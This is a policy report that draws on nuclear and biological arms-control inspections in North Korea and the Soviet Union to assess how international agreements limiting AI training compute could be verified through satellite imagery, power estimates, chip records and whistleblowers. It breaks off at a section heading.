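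Satellite images have done little to settle whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no conclusive evidence for or against the claim. Other analysts have seen new tunnels and boreholes at Lop Nur, but SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites.

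An inspection team could look for radioactive gas or a collapsed cavity, although Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that time has made this harder. The treaty would limit the search to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. If the published coordinates are right, one inspection could not cover both events.

Rusten proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers agree on voluntary monitoring at their test sites before the treaty enters into force. Standard neutron detectors beside an experiment could show whether it had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, even if the explosion was too small for any seismometer outside the country to detect. The arrangement would resemble the 1988 experiment on a much smaller scale. Monitoring would remove one innocent explanation for suspicious activity at the monitored tunnel, though a state could still test in another.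 The Biden administration invited observers from the other four powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

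## North Korea and the Soviet biological programme: visits that met deception

A state that lets observers in can prepare for their visit. The Soviet Union in 1991 and North Korea in 1992 both opened some of their most sensitive buildings to foreign specialists, then misled them about the work done there. The inspectors in North Korea could take samples back to a laboratory, while the visitors to the Soviet Union had to rely mostly on what they saw and what a defector had told their governments.

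### North Korea's declaration and the samples

In 1985 North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. The agreement governing these checks took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May North Korea sent the agency an initial report declaring its nuclear material and plants. The declared plants included a nearly finished building at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It was a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out plutonium that can be used in a bomb.

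Hans Blix, the agency's head, described North Korea's declared history to the UN Security Council in April 1993, in a briefing that IAEA (1993) reproduces. The country said it had run the plant once, in 1990, and had separated a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. Officials told Blix that the only earlier reprocessing was an experiment in 1975–77, which had produced a few grams. They said they had gone from that experiment to the large plant without building a pilot plant.

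Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the plant's liquid waste. Plutonium from a reactor contains several forms, or isotopes, and their proportions change the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. The waste keeps traces of the same mixture, so a laboratory can check whether a plutonium sample and a tank of waste came from the same batch.

A laboratory can also estimate when chemists separated the plutonium. Reprocessing removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years. About 9% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after two years, and about 14% after three. If samples that supposedly come from one reprocessing campaign have different ages, the owner must have run more than one.

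By July 1992 the results no longer matched the declaration. The composition of the waste indicated that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, and the declared plutonium should have left waste that the inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested several reprocessing campaigns. Blix compared the declared plutonium and waste to two gloves that did not match, and said that there should be two more gloves somewhere. But the inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

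Declarations often contain mistakes, as Blix acknowledged, and the agency normally clears them up by asking questions. This resolved some minor discrepancies, but the main ones remained after months of talks.

North Korea had allowed the sampling voluntarily. According to a former inspector interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the American national laboratory PNNL, the hosts did not know how much the agency could learn from a smear or a vial. The agency had only just acquired the technique, through its work in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea had prepared for a weaker test. The agency's advantage was temporary, since other states could learn from North Korea's mistake and prepare for the new technique.

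### Two sites at Yongbyon

The inspectors could search for the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that separating each kilogram produced about 200 cubic metres of waste. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. At Blix's rate, separating that much would produce 1,600 cubic metres of waste, nearly two-thirds of the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

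American intelligence told the agency where some of it might be. In September 1992 two officials visited two places at Yongbyon. One had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency dropped it. The other appeared to be a one-storey building with military equipment inside. The agency later saw American satellite photographs, taken during the building's construction, that showed a lower storey since hidden by landscaping. Its layout strongly suggested a store for nuclear waste.

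Pictures from that autumn showed another site, across the road from a waste store that North Korea had shown to inspectors. Workers were covering the site with earth, and had already removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. Its layout closely resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the agency's inspectors knew. North Korea might have buried old waste for safety, but that would hardly explain removing the road. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) calls the two places Building 500 and the Old Waste Site.

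### The board's demand and North Korea's refusal

Blix first asked for an informal visit, because North Korean officials had invited the agency to see any site, declared or not. In a December cable, he narrowed his interest in the building to what the spaces under its floor were for. North Korea replied that the building was military.

North Korea also objected that the agency was using information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the inspectors replied that the samples and North Korea's own statements had already cast doubt on the declaration, so the agency could not ignore information about two possible waste sites.

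On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which gives inspectors access beyond their routine visits. The agency's agreement with North Korea provided for this, but the agency had never used the power to enter an undeclared site in any country. Later that month, in a closed session of the agency's board of governors, staff explained the mismatched samples and showed the photographs of the waste site before and after its burial. The former inspector recalls that this persuaded the board. On 25 February, without a vote, the board called on North Korea to give access urgently.

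North Korea refused on 10 March, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

North Korea's refusal was fairly strong evidence that it was hiding something. A country that expects an attack may have honest reasons to keep inspectors out of a military building, but the agency had asked only to look under one floor and at one patch of ground, and had offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets. Few compliant states would have left the treaty over that request.

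| Source | What it contributed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration | A precise claim of one campaign, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods | Whether the claim was complete |
| The agency's samples | Signs of several campaigns and of undeclared plutonium and waste | How much plutonium there was, and where |
| American photographs | Two likely waste stores, both disguised | What was inside them |

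With the photographs alone, the board would have had only an American suspicion about a basement and some freshly planted trees. North Korea could not dismiss the samples as foreign intelligence, because they belonged to the agency and North Korea had handed over the material itself. The samples gave the board a reason to take the photographs seriously. The declaration took little effort to write and was apparently false, but without it North Korea could have explained each new finding as another reprocessing campaign that it had never denied.

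### Why satellites helped little with laboratories

Reprocessing leaves a large volume of waste, but a biological weapons programme need not leave anything so visible. A fermenter that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that makes a vaccine, so opening the roof above it, as Soviet crews did for their missile garages, would not reveal its purpose.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also makes legality depend on purpose. When its members set up a group of experts to look for ways to verify it, they asked for measures that could determine whether a state held agents of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification, according to the group's mandate in a United Nations document. A satellite can photograph a fence, a bunker or an outdoor test range, but its images can't show why a state holds an agent.

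The first strong public clue to the Soviet programme was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological plant. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. By the mid-1980s British and American intelligence had collected much other information, but little detail about weapons.

The convention's members had meanwhile agreed to exchange declarations. From 1986 they were supposed to report laboratories with the strictest safety precautions and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants and any weapons work since 1946. The declarations were politically binding, but no treaty required them and nobody checked them. They could not show why a laboratory needed dangerous germs, but they could give other states something to ask about by showing that it existed and was equipped to handle them.

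States could also leave activities out of their reports. Diplomats later said that the United States had not reported some of its secret biological defence work. The Soviet Union helped design the reporting system while running a large weapons programme. A paper published in June 1991 credited both powers with a leading constructive role in the 1986 agreements (UNIDIR, 1991). By then, British and American experts had visited four Soviet institutes and had formed a less favourable view.

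### The visits of January 1991

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a network called Biopreparat that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. The Spectator (1993) puts its workforce in the 1980s at 25,000. Pasechnik said the work included genetically engineered germs. He also convinced British intelligence that some of the weapons were strategic, meaning the Soviet Union could use them against another country's population.

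The British and American ambassadors delivered a private protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet papers to describe what followed. Soviet officials met twice in July to prepare an answer. In August, Foreign Minister Shevardnadze's talking points for his American counterpart included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." He had admitted the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar only ten months earlier, but everyone could see the radar, whereas Soviet officials still had a chance of denying the work in the laboratories.

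Moscow agreed to visits, but the two sides spent months negotiating the team's size, the length of each visit and the exact locations, and the Soviet side used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 a joint team spent two weeks touring four Biopreparat institutes, chosen because Pasechnik knew them well.

In *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for the American television programme Frontline, a British member of the team recalls a steel test chamber with no working light. When a colleague passed him a small torch, one of the hosts seized his hand and held on for several minutes. The chamber's inner door had heavy dents, as if from explosions. Explosions inside a chamber can test how well a weapon spreads germs through the air. The hosts said the door had fitted badly and workmen had hammered it.

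| Place | What the visitors found or asked about | What the hosts said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk, near Moscow | Plague laboratories and chambers for testing airborne germs | Refused access to some of them, citing quarantine |
| Koltsovo, in Siberia | Smallpox research, which technical staff had mentioned | Senior officials denied it |
| Leningrad | Sealed milling machines, which can grind dried germs to a fine powder | Said that the machines ground salt |

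The question about smallpox stopped the tour at Koltsovo for an hour or more while the hosts made phone calls. Davis says the hosts took any photographs themselves and allowed no video.

Davis already believed in a Soviet programme when he arrived, so the physical details he reports are better evidence than the strange atmosphere he describes. Each detail might have had an innocent explanation, but Pasechnik had told the visitors in advance what much of the equipment was for, and they found it where he had said it would be. This also made him more credible about the places nobody visited. Without his information, a team would have seen large, well-equipped institutes with evasive managers, and might have struggled to say what was wrong.

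A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, later confirmed the deception. He had been Biopreparat's first deputy director and had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side before he left for the United States in 1992.

Soviet experts paid a return visit to four American sites in December 1991. They saw derelict equipment from a weapons programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping it in reserve. Davis thinks that some of the visitors believed the American account but that hawks in Moscow prevailed. An honest host could therefore show old equipment and answer questions at length without persuading visitors who had reasons to stay suspicious.

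### The admission of 1992 and the follow-up visits

Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, raised the subject himself with British leaders in early 1992. According to Davis, Yeltsin said he had discovered that the programme was continuing, and he promised to close it. He issued a decree in April. In September a Russian deputy foreign minister told reporters that the Soviet Union had violated the convention (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

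The same month, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. The communiqué promised unlimited access, samples, interviews and recordings. But the agreement guaranteed visits only to non-military sites, and later rules restricted recording and sampling. The lack of guaranteed access to military sites was a serious gap. In another interview, Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, Alibekov says that the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons at defence ministry facilities.

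British and American officials made the first visit in November 1992, going to Pasechnik's old institute to observe a Russian inquiry. They ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on, but the visiting officials did not accept this.

Four more visits followed in October 1993 and January 1994, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. At three of the sites the teams saw signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production equipment in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. The two sides then argued about what counted as a site. Russia treated neighbouring buildings with a different legal owner as separate sites, and would open them only if the visitors gave up a visit elsewhere.

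In return for the visits meant to expose a Soviet violation, Russia also demanded visits of its own, some of them to private companies. The drug maker Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Pfizer's reaction alarmed the rest of American industry and contributed to Washington's decision in 2001 to reject a verification protocol for the convention, which made it harder to inspect anyone.

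### Why states keep what they know from inspectors

In both countries, the visitors knew where to look because of outside information. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that IAEA inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear facilities. Governments often withhold these tips.

Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. Evidence may lead others to act against a violator, but if its source is revealed, the violator may move equipment, switch to another communication channel or arrest an informer. They call this an adaptation cost. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the CIA concluded that the publicity had damaged its ability to collect intelligence. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan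 was lying about its nuclear weapons programme but kept them secret, even though publishing them would have helped to organise pressure on Pakistan.

The dilemma disappears if the violator cannot adapt or already knows about the source. Soviet officials knew that Pasechnik had defected and could guess what he was saying, so Britain revealed comparatively little by confronting them with it. The main reasons for discretion were political. President Bush did not mention the programme to Gorbachev at their Malta summit in December 1989, where they had Germany's future to discuss. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* also argues that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing how often states break it.

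An international body that keeps secrets well can reduce the risk that a violator will adapt once intelligence about it is shared. Scholars usually value such bodies because they spread information, but Carnegie and Carson think that they sometimes need to protect it. A government can then let trained staff examine its intelligence and act on it without showing it to everyone else. The IAEA did something like this when it showed the American pictures in a closed meeting, though the protection was far from complete because its board had 35 governments. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate, so London and Washington had nobody to give Pasechnik's evidence to except each other and Moscow.

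Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Their theory predicts the increase in sharing. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to better protection of secrets alone, because the agency also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, partly as a result of events in Iraq and North Korea.

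### When the intelligence is wrong

Governments can give inspectors photographs of a rival's suspicious building and withhold those of a friend's, and the inspectors will not know what they are missing. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but considers it critical to effective verification. North Korea's complaint about third-party information was self-serving but had some basis, because in 1992 the IAEA could not buy comparable satellite pictures and had to rely on what governments gave it.

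Tips given in good faith can also be wrong. One of the two places the agency visited in September 1992 was a false lead, which a short visit was enough to rule out. Later in the decade, American intelligence wrongly concluded that an underground site at Kumchang-ni was nuclear. North Korea let American inspectors visit it twice, and they found nothing amiss.

The most serious test came in Iraq, where UN inspectors returned in November 2002, again under Blix. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American intelligence to the Security Council, including drawings of mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The drawings relied heavily on the account of an Iraqi defector in Germany, whom American agencies had not questioned themselves. He later admitted inventing the story. Those who heard Pasechnik's claims, by contrast, could check them at four institutes before committing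 themselves publicly.

The United States also gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency examined them and told the Security Council on 7 March that they were not authentic. Blix's inspectors had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March, and American investigators later found no such stocks either.

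Sharing the documents exposed a mistake that might have survived if they had stayed secret. The inspectors had no stake in the original judgement and could compare the intelligence with what they found. They could report the result, but they could not make the government that had supplied the intelligence wait for it or believe it. An arrangement for sharing intelligence therefore needs a way to test tips, and it needs governments that are willing to change their minds when a tip fails the test.

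### What exposure did not achieve

Iklé's question about what follows detection had no satisfactory answer in either North Korea or Russia. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, but continued to limit inspections. The IAEA reported that North Korea again stopped inspectors from doing agreed work at the Radiochemical Laboratory in March 1994. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The freeze restricted future production but did not establish how much plutonium North Korea had already separated. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2023, 38 North reported new activity at the Old Waste Site and wrote that inspecting the site and Building 500 could still provide important information about the past.

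Russia admitted the old violation but never gave a full account of it. Some Biopreparat institutes dismantled equipment or moved to civilian work, though lack of money may have contributed as much as foreign pressure. Several of the programme's senior managers kept their jobs, and the military laboratories stayed closed to visitors. Britain and the United States had other business with Yeltsin and did not want to weaken him. The last step in the process was an April 1996 letter from Foreign Minister Yevgeny Primakov, which Washington never answered.

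## What outsiders can observe of AI computing

A data center for advanced AI is hard to miss, like a plutonium plant, but outsiders can tell little about its purpose by looking at it, as with a germ laboratory.

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's internal settings. Researchers measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would cap the FLOP in one training run or the number of chips in one place. To check compliance, a state would have to find the other side's large data centers and judge what the chips in them were doing.

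In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list five kinds of information a state could collect without the other side's permission: satellite images, electricity data, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers' reports. They call all five national technical means. This is a broader use of the term than in the Cold War treaties, and the non-interference clauses in those treaties would do little to protect a whistleblower. They suggest that states could still strengthen remote sensing by promising not to interfere with it, as in START.

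### What large-scale training needs

| What training needs | How an outsider might learn of it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Satellite images, building permits | Warehouses and factories can look similar |
| Cooling | Fans and cooling towers in satellite images | Some designs have no fans visible from above |
| Power | Substations, backup generators, grid records | Other industries also use power day and night |
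| Networking | Suppliers' records | The equipment is indoors |
| Specialised chips | Manufacturers' and customers' records | A record of the buyer may not show where the chips are |
| Skilled staff | Interviews, job records, whistleblowers | Small projects employ few people |

Chips are the easiest part of AI computing to trace at the source, because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They consider a secret factory for advanced AI chips infeasible today.

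Buildings and cooling equipment are visible from space. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can recognise the main features of a very large data center in images with 50-centimetre resolution. The main hall usually has a flat, pale roof. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. These patterns come mainly from American sites and vary elsewhere. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be indoors.

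### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes estimates of the power and computing capacity of large AI data centers. Its work gives some idea of what a government could do with commercial images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the process:

1. Researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements, social media or earlier research. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.
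2. They check for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.
3. They identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, turns these figures into a cooling capacity.
4. They convert the cooling capacity into the power that the computing equipment can draw, since nearly all of that power ends up as heat.
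5. They estimate which chips the site uses, and from that how much computing it can do.

The formula for the fourth step is

computing power in megawatts = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch then multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better information.

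One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 15 MW per fan. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

Few estimates are this close. Epoch warns that actual cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. For the Omaha building, the range would be 105 to 421 MW. Observed errors have been smaller. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, and Epoch calculates that 80% of its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4. However, Epoch tuned the model using some of the same reference figures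 after larger errors early on, so the model may be less accurate for new sites.

An analyst can also misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Using several sources helps to catch such mistakes. Epoch has six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates came from direct reports of the site's capacity, which a state hiding a data center would not publish. The method has mostly been tried on American companies that file permits for their diesel generators and often advertise their projects.

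Images are still useful for checking what owners say. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, with the companies' public statements. At both sites, the visible activity was inconsistent with those statements.

### What the estimate leaves unknown

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the whole site's electrical power for computing at 237 MW and its computing capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the performance of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The page's cost figure of $9 billion is the power multiplied by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so it adds no evidence about the site.

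The power estimate relies partly on equipment that anyone can see, but the computing estimate also depends on which chips are inside. Epoch usually infers the chips from what the owner was buying about three months before the equipment came into use. It expects Omaha to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028 with 395 MW. Computing capacity would grow 4.5-fold while power grew 1.7-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. An observer who knew the power but guessed the wrong generation of chips could be wrong about the computing capacity by a factor of two or more.

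In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware, argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's results support the Federation on power, but Heim and Pilz are still right that images reveal little about the number and type of chips.

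Epoch lists the AI laboratory Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as "speculative". The user is often harder to guess at other sites, because AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from cloud companies, often under secret contracts. Customers can also share a site and spread their computing across many sites. Outsiders therefore cannot check a limit on how much computing a particular laboratory uses just by looking at buildings.

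The definition of a site matters too. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* treats buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart, even if no network connects them. A treaty that limited the size of a data center would need its own rule for what counts as one. During the visits to biological institutes in the 1990s, Russia used a narrow definition of a site to keep visitors out of neighbouring buildings.

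The purpose of the computing is the hardest thing to observe, because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions from users of an old one. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. Heat images may show whether a site is running, because chips in constant use keep its temperature steady all day, but they do not show what the chips are calculating.

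### Easier to find than to judge

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties explain why some technologies are so hard to control. The first is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. An agreement needs closer monitoring when distinguishability is low. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes monitoring more dangerous, because inspectors will also learn about things the agreement does not cover.

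| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few other uses** | Long-range ballistic missiles: best prospects | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections, but acceptable ones |
| **Many other uses** | Warships and aircraft: national intelligence or restricted inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, drones: a "dead zone" |

They applied these properties to 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to agree on limits for almost everything in the dead zone. In the late 1970s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States said it would never use the shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal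 too much about American space systems.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect insurmountable challenges in controlling it. They are thinking mainly of AI as software, whose purpose may be apparent only from its code. Chips and data centers are easier to observe. War on the Rocks places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are visible and have one purpose, and biotechnology, which is neither visible nor limited to one purpose. A cluster is large and uses a great deal of power, but it may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs at the same time.

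Nuclear plants posed a similar problem. In 1967 an American official wrote that states could often locate nuclear facilities on their own but could rarely tell what went on inside them without inspection. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted inspectors because nuclear technology had few other uses, so a visit to a reactor revealed little about the rest of a country's forces. Close inspection of an AI cluster, by contrast, might reveal how quickly the country could expand its computing, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work.

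The word "insurmountable" is therefore probably too strong for a limit on the size of data centers, because outsiders can estimate their size. It is more plausible for a limit on what people do inside them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could instead regulate how they use AI, since others can observe the effects. They admit that a response would then come only after the damage.

### Looking for undeclared sites

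Epoch estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing in December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The figure had been 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Neither figure measures how much outsiders can detect, because Epoch concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. Much of the computing missing from the catalogue may therefore not be hidden.

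Koopmanschap and Barten examine how detection gets harder as facilities shrink.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The figure rests on a single study, which used a computer program to search satellite images for data centers. The program found every data center above 10 MW in the test and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is thin and that intelligence agencies may do better.

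The program's usefulness also depends on how often it flags ordinary buildings. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, a search of 200,000 large buildings would produce 200 false leads. As with the Open Skies flights, an observer would do much better with a tip about where to look.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is hiding a facility, outsiders cannot rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult. A site of 100,000 would have about half the capacity of Google's site in Omaha.

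**Electricity.** Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for large, constant loads in grid data. A 10 MW site stands out in a utility's records, but between 335 and 1,325 known data centers worldwide are larger than that, and this is probably an undercount. Smelters, chemical plants and 137 American cryptocurrency mines can also draw power around the clock. To see the records, an observer needs the utility's cooperation or a spy.

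**Sales records.** Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, without naming the owners, and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that suppliers of other specialised data center parts also have useful records, but that a well-hidden site with strict secrecy could escape all these methods.

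A government can offer whistleblowers money and protection. The American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. It awarded $83 million to three people who reported misconduct at Merrill Lynch, which had agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016. An employee of a secret state project would take a much greater risk and might be unable to contact anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews with staff, but these would require the state's agreement. Pasechnik could describe the Soviet biological programme only after he defected.

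Combining these sources improves the odds of detection as long as they fail for different reasons. But a smaller site needs less cooling, less power, fewer chips and fewer staff, so it is harder to find with any source, and combining sources helps less.

The most precise published estimate, made by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project and reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, is that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that both governments cooperate, order manufacturers to open their customer records and send auditors, so it is weak evidence of what one state could find by itself. Even with that cooperation, the untracked 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000.

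The group treats such figures as provisional in its other work. *Plan A*, its list of suggestions for further work, calls its modelling of secret projects a "current best guess". A comment in *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before any allowance for detection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an agreement to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, argues that supplier audits, satellites, inspections and whistleblowers would make large secret projects hard to hide. This is plausible for very large sites, but nobody has tested it against a state that was trying to hide one, and no published detection rate for undeclared computing is well supported.

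According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, the IAEA's older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities. Yet in every case, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. AI may allow less time for discovery, because someone who already has the chips faces no delay comparable to the years needed to produce material for a bomb.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit

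Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a set limit, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The table shows roughly how long facilities of different sizes would take to reach these limits, assuming they use H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Limit on one training run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
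|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 15 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 days | 15 days | 5 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |

Satellites could probably find a site large enough to break the highest limit within a year, unless its owner hid it well. But a site too small for satellites to identify could break the lowest limit in about two weeks. MIRI's agreement, which uses the limit of 10²⁴, would therefore also require monitoring clusters of as few as 16 H100s. Finding them would require chip records and access to data centers.

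Each of these limits will allow more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take 10²⁷, and a developer could train it without exceeding the highest limit. Observers could still measure computing as accurately as before, but a developer could stay under the limit and train a more capable model than the negotiators had intended to allow.

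Governments could lower the limit each year as algorithms improve, but smaller facilities, which outsiders have most trouble finding, could then break it. Better chips also reduce the size of the site needed. Epoch's projection for Omaha implies about 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt by 2028. If the computing needed for a given capability also halved every year, a capability that now requires a 110 MW site would require only about 10 MW two years later. This is only an illustration, because Omaha's average includes older chips and the halving rate is invented. Koopmanschap and Barten add that new training methods need less communication between chips, so developers can spread the work over several smaller sites.

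A state could instead try to slow research on algorithms. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two governments let computing grow but tightly restrict research on better training methods. They do this because a secret project can copy the permitted developers' algorithms but not their chips, so it falls further behind as their computing grows. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra computing "dry tinder", because developers could quickly turn it to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project accepts that limiting computing would be easier to enforce. Research on algorithms needs no new building or cooling tower, so a government would have to learn about it mainly from the researchers or from records inside their laboratories.

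## Agreed transparency measures proposed for AI

Outsiders can estimate how big a data center is, but they need the owner's help to learn what its chips are computing. Researchers have proposed forms of help that range from a phone call to monitoring equipment on every cable. The table lists seven in rough order of cost and intrusiveness. An asterisk marks a comparison that goes beyond the sources.

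| Measure | Closest treaty design | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Crisis hotlines and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | The United States has announced a channel with China |
| Registers of sites and chips | START I's data exchange | No agreement, although companies have many of the records |
| Visible shutdowns | The INF Treaty's open garage roofs* | No agreement, although satellites can already record heat |
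| Visits and resident inspectors | START I and IAEA inspections | No agreement, but no new technology needed |
| Network taps | Monitoring at the gates of the Votkinsk plant | On sale, but not in a form that rival states could both trust |
| Rerunning declared work | New START's warhead count on a missile chosen by inspectors* | Researchers have worked out parts of the method |
| Secure hardware | The IAEA's seals and cameras | Some chips have security features that a state might defeat |

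### Notices, registers and shutdowns

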